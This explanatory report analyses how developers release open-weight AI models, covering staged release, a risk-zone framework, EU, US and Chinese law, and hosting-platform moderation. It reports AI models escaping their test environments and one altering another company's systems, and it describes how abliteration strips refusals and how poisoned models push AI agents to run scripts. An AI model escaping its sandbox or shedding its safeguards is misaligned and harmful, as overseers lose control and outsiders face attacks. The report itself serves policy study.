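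| Option | What the developer still controls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Who uses the model, for what, and whether outsiders know it exists | Outside criticism and income from customers |
| Hosted service | Filters, logs, account bans, corrections and withdrawal | Knowledge of what users really intend |
| Structured access for researchers | The choice of researchers, their conditions and when access ends | Some secrecy about the model |
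| Weights for approved users | The choice of first recipients and a contract with them | Any technical hold on the copies |
| Public weights with a restrictive licence | The right to sue, and to refuse permission for some uses | The choice of recipients |
| Full release | Only advice, such as urging people to update | Everything else |

Secrecy makes a model harder for outsiders to evaluate. When Google announced its image generator Imagen without letting outsiders use it, the public could judge it only by examples the company had chosen. Solaiman notes that developers can pick flattering ones, for instance by showing animals or silhouettes instead of people. Outsiders can check a model better when it is offered as a hosted service, though they still can't examine the weights.

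Structured access lets selected people do more with a model than ordinary customers can, such as using it with fewer filters, while the developer keeps the weights. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Structured access suits dangerous capabilities that defenders also need, but the company decides who counts as a defender and may never invite a volunteer who maintains an obscure but widely used program.

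### GPT-2 and the value of a delay

OpenAI made staged release famous with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company said it would hold back the largest version because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a version with 124 million weights that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. During those months, OpenAI studied the risks with outside partners. Solaiman worked on that release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face.

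When OpenAI published the last version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics concluded that the alarm had been silly, which doesn't follow, because the public had only weaker versions for the first six months. But the lack of evidence does mean that nobody could point to a harm the delay had prevented.

OpenAI also couldn't control how long the delay lasted. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Holding back a model delays access only until somebody else releases an equivalent. Copying a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so fewer people can do it, but several companies publish rival models every few months.

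Another drawback of releasing a model in increasing sizes is that the developer cannot take back a size it has already released. OpenAI could only stop before releasing the next one. A developer that instead hosts its model and gradually gives more people access can reverse every step until it publishes the weights.

Solaiman found that developers limited access to language models more often after GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. They may have done this out of caution, but they may also have wanted to earn money by selling access.

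### How the LLaMA weights escaped

Meta tried giving weights only to approved users. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and invited researchers to apply for copies. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread too widely for this to contain them. Within days a programmer had written free software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

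Solaiman had warned about this weakness a few weeks earlier. Researchers share files with colleagues, and a developer can't see them do it. Solaiman still thought the barrier was worth having because it makes sharing harder. Weights can also leak when a developer keeps them in-house. The weights of Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the image generator as a hosted service.

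The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of 50 users leaks them is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 1,000 users, it is about 63%. Gated weights may therefore suit a handful of laboratories with good security, but a developer that approves thousands of people should expect a leak and test the model as if it were going to publish it.

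The leak took away Meta's choice of when the public got the first version, but the company still released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July for almost anyone to download.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI combined several of these options for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", according to the model card *GLM-5.3*. Chosen security partners were to test the model first in controlled settings. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI called this "a staged approach to release".

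KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.AI initially restricted the most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users. Before Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, other customers could use the hosted model on subscriptions starting at $18 a month.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no date for publishing the weights. Still, a researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI works with Z.AI on risk management, so this praise is not fully independent.

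It is unclear how much two weeks could achieve. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carried over to the released weights, and people can undo it.

A month later, Anthropic found that simple tricks usually got past the remaining safeguards. The two-week delay may still have made the model somewhat harder to trick, because nobody has published the same test on the 14 August version. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.AI could settle this by publishing results for both versions.

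Defenders may have gained more. Axios reported that by the time of the announcement, Z.AI's models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in Linux, which runs much of the internet. Z.AI also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. Two weeks is enough for a well-staffed company to fix an urgent flaw, but security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and hospitals or small firms may take months to install the fix. The defenders Anthropic chose had Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

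A delay also lets a company change its mind. Z.AI weakened this benefit by announcing the release date in advance (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). It could have postponed the release again, but its customers were expecting the weights, and two weeks left little time to investigate a worrying result. Solaiman thinks serious research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

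Z.AI admitted that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after 28 August. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month. Automated systems and repeat visitors inflate such counts, but nobody could track down all the copies now.

### What the licence is for

GLM-5.3's licence lets people use, alter and sell the model. It sets one condition, for companies that sell access to models or fine-tuning and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Cornelißen reports that these companies must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use of the model, and that Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Noze's article on *GLM-5.3* gives the same account and mentions exemptions for some products aimed at end users.

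Li Zixuan of Z.AI described the condition more narrowly. According to a Chinese news report on *GLM-5.3*, Li said that a company above the threshold needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 itself as a service. By Li's account, a cloud company that wants the model only for its own programmers would not need the review.

Security is one argument for the condition, since the largest hosts could put GLM-5.3 in front of millions of people and Z.AI has reason to check their filters and monitoring first. But these companies also have large security departments, and the review doesn't cover the most worrying cases, such as a small host with no monitoring or a criminal with a private copy.

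The condition makes more sense commercially. Companies of that size that rent out AI models include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, and any of them could undercut Z.AI's own hosted service. Z.AI charges $4.40 per million tokens of output, so it loses income when a customer goes elsewhere. Because these rivals need its approval, Z.AI can delay them or bargain for a share of the revenue. Meta's licence for Llama 2 similarly required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Meta didn't call this a security measure.

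Z.AI may have had both motives. It released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. This fits either motive, because the full GLM-5.3 is better at hacking and is also the model that rivals would most like to sell. Published review criteria, applied equally to every large host, would make the security explanation more convincing.

### The framework's four dimensions

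Tse and colleagues set out how a developer could make such decisions more systematically. They published their framework after the release of GLM-5.3 and use it as an example. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment** is where people will run the model and under what rules. A bank with its own security staff is a different environment from a hobbyist's computer.
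- **Threat source** is whatever could set off the harm. It includes criminals of every level of skill and money, but also careless operators and faults in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without added safeguards. The abilities that matter most are the "bottleneck" ones, without which a particular harm could not happen.
- **Societal resilience** is how well society can withstand the harm and recover. Fast software updates add to it, as do companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

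The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than the society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country that updates its software quickly but unacceptable in one that doesn't. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each dimension.

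The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the model's refusals or retrains it for harm, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release, access for approved researchers or a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers only after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, it can't recall them, and society has to rely on other defences.

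### Why open release needs a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for some crime, and society can tolerate ten successes a year. If a closed model's safeguards stop 90% of them, 100 get through, and the developer can tolerate a model that gives each of them a 10% chance of success. If an open model's safeguards are easy to remove, all 1,000 get through, so the tolerable chance falls to 1%. If free and private access attracts another 1,000 people, it falls to 0.5%.

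The developer of the open model must measure that chance after retraining, when it may be several times higher than at release.

The gap between the thresholds depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If they stop only half of attempts, the closed model's limit is 2%, twice the limit for an open model with the same number of users. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold for closed models assumes competent management inside the company. They also think developers of open models might be able to raise their thresholds over time, as outsiders find and fix problems. In the example, if defenders used the open model to double the number of crimes that society can absorb, the model's limit would double too.

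### An invented model

A hypothetical company has trained Heron, a model with 200 billion weights that is good at programming. Before testing it, the staff list the harms a release might cause and choose hacking and biology as the most serious. To test hacking, they use a practice network that resembles a small company's. They decide that Heron needs extra precautions if, after retraining, it can take over the network in more than 5% of attempts, and that they will suspend the release if it succeeds in more than 30%.

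Heron refuses most requests and takes over the network in one of 50 runs. The staff then simulate an attacker by removing its refusals and training it on hacking tasks for a week, after which it succeeds in six. The best open-weight model already available succeeds in four after the same treatment. In biology, Heron adds nothing to what that model can do.

For the enabling capability, the staff have to use the 12% from after the retraining, not the 2% from before it. The threat source could be a skilled developer, because at 4 bits per weight Heron takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. A professional team could also publish an uncensored copy for everyone else. The company assumes no monitoring in the deployment environment because it won't know who uses the model or where. Resilience is uneven because large firms install security updates within days while small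 clinics take months.

The staff put Heron in the green zone for biology and the yellow zone for hacking. They sensibly follow the stricter result and withhold the weights. For three months, security partners use a hosted version to look for flaws in common software, and the software's makers fix most of the flaws found. The company also gives Heron more training in refusing attacks.

In new tests, the released version never succeeds, but the retrained version still takes over the old practice network in 12% of runs, so the extra refusal training gives no protection against a determined attacker. On a network with the latest fixes, the retrained version succeeds in two of 50 runs (4%). The model is as capable as before, but the delay has reduced the risk by giving society time to improve its defences.

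The directors disagree about whether the company can now publish the weights. One says yes, because 4% is below the limit and a similar model is already public. Another points out that two successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, and that many clinics haven't installed the fixes. The company could run more tests to settle the statistical question, but the framework gives no rule for how many clinics must be up to date, so the company has to decide that.

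### Rules that a developer sets and judges

A company that makes this decision alone has a conflict of interest, because it wrote the limits, ran the tests and wants the customers. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's release of gpt-oss on these grounds, although OpenAI had delayed the model for extra tests and tried to make it dangerous before publishing it. They object that OpenAI used its own framework without outside oversight, and that it compared gpt-oss with existing models, which keep getting more capable.

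The criticism is a little too strong, since METR and other experts carried out an earlier review and OpenAI changed some tests on outside advice. But none of those experts could have stopped the release.

One company's rules also don't bind its competitors. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. A developer that spends months on safety may lose users to one that doesn't. Z.AI also has shareholders to consider. KrASIA reports that the company's shares rose more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3 and the delay, though we can't infer the cause from one day's trading.

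Z.AI helped write the framework, chose the partners who tested GLM-5.3 and decided when the testing was complete. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example without stating which zone the model was in. By their definitions, a developer should publish weights without restrictions only in the green zone, where even uncensored copies are an acceptable risk. More refusal training would be very unlikely to have put GLM-5.3 in that zone. Z.AI could argue that defenders benefited enough from the model to outweigh the danger, but it would need to show evidence.

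The people who write a framework also choose which dangers it covers. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They may be right, but a company that publishes weights helped decide whether to include that risk.

Voluntary rules are still better than none. They give staff grounds to object before a release and let outsiders compare a company's behaviour with its promises. Tse and colleagues also recommend outside audits with full access to the weights, which would catch some self-serving judgements. A developer could make its rules harder to bend by publishing numerical limits before testing and leaving the release date open until the results are in. It could still change an inconvenient limit, unless a law gave somebody else the power to object.

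## Which laws reach the developers of open models?

Developers don't need a government's permission to publish a model's weights in the European Union, the United States or China. The EU has the most detailed safety rules for powerful models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break them. Two American states require large developers to publish their safety plans. China could stop its companies from releasing weights, but has so far let the leading companies release them.

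### What the EU excuses open models from

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The rules bind the "provider", meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU and charge nothing.

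A provider's duties depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The table combines the duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 53* and *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
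| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The EU AI Act's exemption for open models covers paperwork and the requirement to appoint an EU representative. The Act's reasoning is that published weights already make a model fairly transparent. The weights don't show what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. Below the systemic-risk level, neither open nor closed models need the safety tests.

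To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its design and information on how to use it, and let anyone use, alter and share it for free. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions in the licence, but not research-only licences or limits that depend on the number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 2 would therefore not qualify, and GLM-5.3's probably would not either because of its security review for very large companies. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify. A developer can sell an optional hosted service without losing the exemption.

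### When the exemption ends

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model comes under the systemic-risk rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed that threshold or will cross it, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model still isn't among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make it safe enough to be exempt from the rules. This restriction is sensible for open weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

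Under the guidelines, the threshold for "high-impact" in the definition will rise as the best models improve. The developer of an open-weight model six months behind the best could use this wording to argue that the model falls below the threshold, even if it is far more capable than any model that existed when the Act passed. The Commission might reject that argument.

### How an efficient model stays below the line

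The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training operations *C* of a large language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm computes how to adjust the weights. Many large open-weight models use only some of their weights for each token. For these "mixture-of-experts" models, *P* should be the number of active weights rather than the total.

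Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 28% below the threshold. The developer could train the model on almost 42 trillion tokens before crossing it.

Real models give similar results. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Moonshot AI's 2025 model. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active weights and more than 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro.

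| Model | Operations in the main stage of training | Share of the EU line (10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 7.2 × 10^24 | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | at least 94% |

V4-Pro is too close to the threshold to say which side it falls on. Training on about 34 trillion tokens would have put it over, and so would later training equal to about 6% of the main stage. The guidelines count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data toward the total. But they allow developers' estimates to be off by 30%, so an acceptable estimate could put V4-Pro on either side.

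They also let a developer leave out of its count the computing power used to train a model that it then distils into another. DeepSeek trained several specialist models from V4's base and distilled them into one, so it may not have to count much of the computing power this took. A company that distilled a rival's model wouldn't have to count the computing power the rival used to train it either.

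On UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, V4-Pro was only five months behind a leading closed model. If V4-Pro is below the Act's computing-power threshold and nothing else brings it under the systemic-risk rules, the Act doesn't require DeepSeek to test it for any danger. The main weakness of such a threshold is that better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a model can become able to do more harm without coming any closer to the threshold.

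An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons acknowledged that DeepSeek had matched the capabilities of leading models with less computing power, and that the EU should adjust the threshold over time. The threshold may also become too broad. According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covered only a handful of models when the Act passed but may cover hundreds within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

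The European Commission can designate efficient models individually. *Recital 111* lists factors for it to consider, such as the quality and size of the training data, and the Commission has also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable public report that the Commission had designated a model this way.

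Designation may also come too late for open weights. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to tell the Commission about its model in advance, so officials may not learn what the model can do until thousands of people have downloaded it.

### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they obey the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They work out how each could lead to harm, test the model, estimate the risk and compare it with limits they set beforehand. They may release the model only if they judge every risk acceptable.

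The developer sends its safety framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also use independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as another that already complies.

One part of the Code resembles an internal review board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. They still work for the company, and the company chooses its own limits. But it must record those limits in a document that goes to the AI Office, so it can't quietly change them after a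 bad test result.

The Code makes some allowance for open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that, because misuse is hard to monitor after release, the Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Developers no longer have to protect the weights from theft once they have published them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI have signed. As of January 2026, Meta had refused and Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't signed, so several of the best-known publishers of open weights were missing. The Act still applies to them, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

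### Who is responsible for an altered copy?

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

Removing refusals takes far less training than the rule requires. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their filtered models took about 0.06% as much training as the original, or one six-hundredth of the rule's threshold. Many people who publish uncensored derivatives are probably also outside the Act because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

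The rule spares university departments and small companies a lot of paperwork. It also means that if the original model poses systemic risk, only its developer has to consider what a cheaply altered copy could do, and otherwise nobody does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if the discussions aren't enough. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data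 Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A recall order is much weaker against open weights, because it can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

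The EU's AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. He wants the office to use its powers more actively.

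In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package did not change the rules for general-purpose models, but it postponed those for high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

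The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and gives authorities a clear case against the operator of a nudify app. It will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded image generator at home, because nobody else sees what that person makes.

### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for what other people do with their models' weights, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

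These duties also covered "derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with at least that much computation, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible as the developer of a new model. The original developer would have remained responsible for cheap alterations such as removing refusals.

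Supporters thought this was fair because developers know that people strip out refusals, and "reasonable care" doesn't mean guaranteeing safety. Opponents feared that no company would publish weights if a court could blame it for a stranger's changes. Legislators made some concessions to opponents. The requirement to be able to shut a model down would have applied only to copies the developer controlled. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

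Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. The efficient open-weight models released since then have strengthened that objection, but it supports setting a better threshold as much as it supports having no law.

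### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
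| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. Developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment with each new model. Neither law exempts open-weight models or lets an official block a release. New York's original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators removed that provision.

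SB 53 addresses one weakness of voluntary safety frameworks by letting California fine a large developer that breaks its own published rules. But developers can still write rules that are easy to meet.

The two state laws do not cover efficient models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose main stage of training took about 9% of the operations needed to reach the laws' threshold. Even if a model passes the threshold, its developer may be a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, which would have lighter duties than Meta or Amazon.

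The federal government may also try to block these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. The department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring the challenges. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so blocking one would take an act of Congress or a successful challenge in court.

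### Should the federal review cover open weights?

The federal review that apparently excludes open-weight models is officially voluntary. MacCarthy, however, calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses could face export controls or some other intervention. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Nvidia benefits from the spread of open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

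Defenders of the exclusion argue that open models help small companies compete, and that testing a model's safeguards is pointless if people can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy mentions a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked.

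MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safety features by fine-tuning it. This reply is weak, because the company that hosts a closed model can reject the fine-tuning data or close the account. A better reply is that reviewers should still test open models, but should first remove the refusals themselves and then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The best argument for including open models is that their developers can't undo a release. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which would get no federal review under the reported exclusion. Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, according to researchers MacCarthy cites, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

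Supporters of the exclusion have a stronger argument when they question what a review would achieve. A voluntary programme can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so it might only delay American competitors. Its standards are also secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had treated an open model fairly. Publishing the standards would fix the second problem but not the first.

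### China's unsettled position

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and mostly concern services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues observe that they focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected behaviour. The rules were not designed to control what foreigners do with downloaded weights.

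In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for stronger awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control. Some observers took the call for openness as full support for publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees because Xi also raised these risks. Webster thinks the government wants both development and security and hasn't decided how to balance them.

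The Chinese government can stop domestic companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Open releases also bring China prestige, put its technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change it. He wrote before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both models are much better at hacking than the ones he discussed, and the government allowed both releases.

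This creates a risk for everyone who relies on Chinese models, because the Chinese government could end the supply of new ones with a single decision, though copies already published would remain.

### Licences, review boards and the people they miss

A licensing law would go further than any of these rules by requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. In 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license and audit developers of advanced models. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers of release, in which developers may open a model further only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. MacCarthy wants compulsory reviews and a ban on models that fail them.

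Legislators would have to choose between licensing developers and approving each model. To license a developer, as with a bank, a regulator would check that the company has competent staff and sound procedures. To approve a model, as with a new medicine, it would examine the product itself. Model approval suits open weights better, because a competent company can still train a model that is too dangerous to publish. A board with the power to refuse approval would be close to what Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind. California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but only to update thresholds and issue rules and guidance.

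Such a board would need many more experts than the EU's evaluation unit has now. Large companies could also use it to keep out smaller ones, because months of waiting would be harder on a start-up.

The most common objection is that these laws would bind careful developers and miss anonymous and foreign ones. Few people can afford to train a leading model, so anonymous developers matter less at the training stage. But they can cheaply alter a published model, and a licensing law would do little to prevent this except by stopping the original release.

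The laws have a larger gap with foreign developers, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The EU and the United States can make safety a condition of doing business in their markets, and Z.AI wants paying customers there. But a company can give up those customers and still publish its weights online.

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could each train a model that would be dangerous to publish. Three are domestic and careful, and each has a 5% chance of publishing its model in a given year. The other two are abroad, and each has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is 1 − 0.95^3 × 0.8^2, or about 45%. A licensing law that completely stopped the three domestic companies but did not reach the two abroad would lower that chance only to 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%.

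The law would reduce the total risk much more if the three companies were less careful. If each of them also had a 20% chance, the law would reduce the total from 67% to the same 36%. The objection therefore depends on how cautious the regulated companies would be without a law, and competition may make them less cautious.

To address the foreign gap, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The two governments planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. In the original example, an agreement that stopped one of the two foreign companies would reduce the chance from 36% to 20%, more than licensing all three careful companies would.

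## What can still be controlled once weights are public?

Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. But most people get their copies from a few websites, many need rented computers to run the largest models, and an attacker with a model still needs a vulnerable target. The websites, the companies that rent out the computers, and the potential targets can therefore still intervene.

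### Hosting platforms

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models. Nvidia has agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion and says it will keep the site open to models from every developer. The site's owner has a lot of influence over how easily an ordinary person can find an uncensored derivative of an open model.

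In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Abliteration removes refusals without retraining the model. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on one pattern in its internal activity. If somebody edits the weights so that this pattern can't form, the model mostly stops refusing. Heretic is a free program that does this automatically.

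The 6,500 models are only about 0.2% of the site's total. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses unlabelled models and may include several compressed versions of the same one. It also doesn't show how many people use the models, or for what.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. An abliterated model doesn't clearly break this rule, because it answers harmless and harmful questions alike. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". That's a fair description, but it also matters what the model is able to answer. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safety training complied with every harmful request.

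In early October Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download only after accepting conditions. Other uploaders openly advertised their models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the rest. If it bases removal on the advertised purpose, an uploader can get around the policy by choosing a milder name.

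A platform can act quickly when the case is clear. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five that were designed to attack the people who downloaded them, and these had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer, and three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five were labelled uncensored or abliterated, so the victims were probably people looking for a model without refusals.

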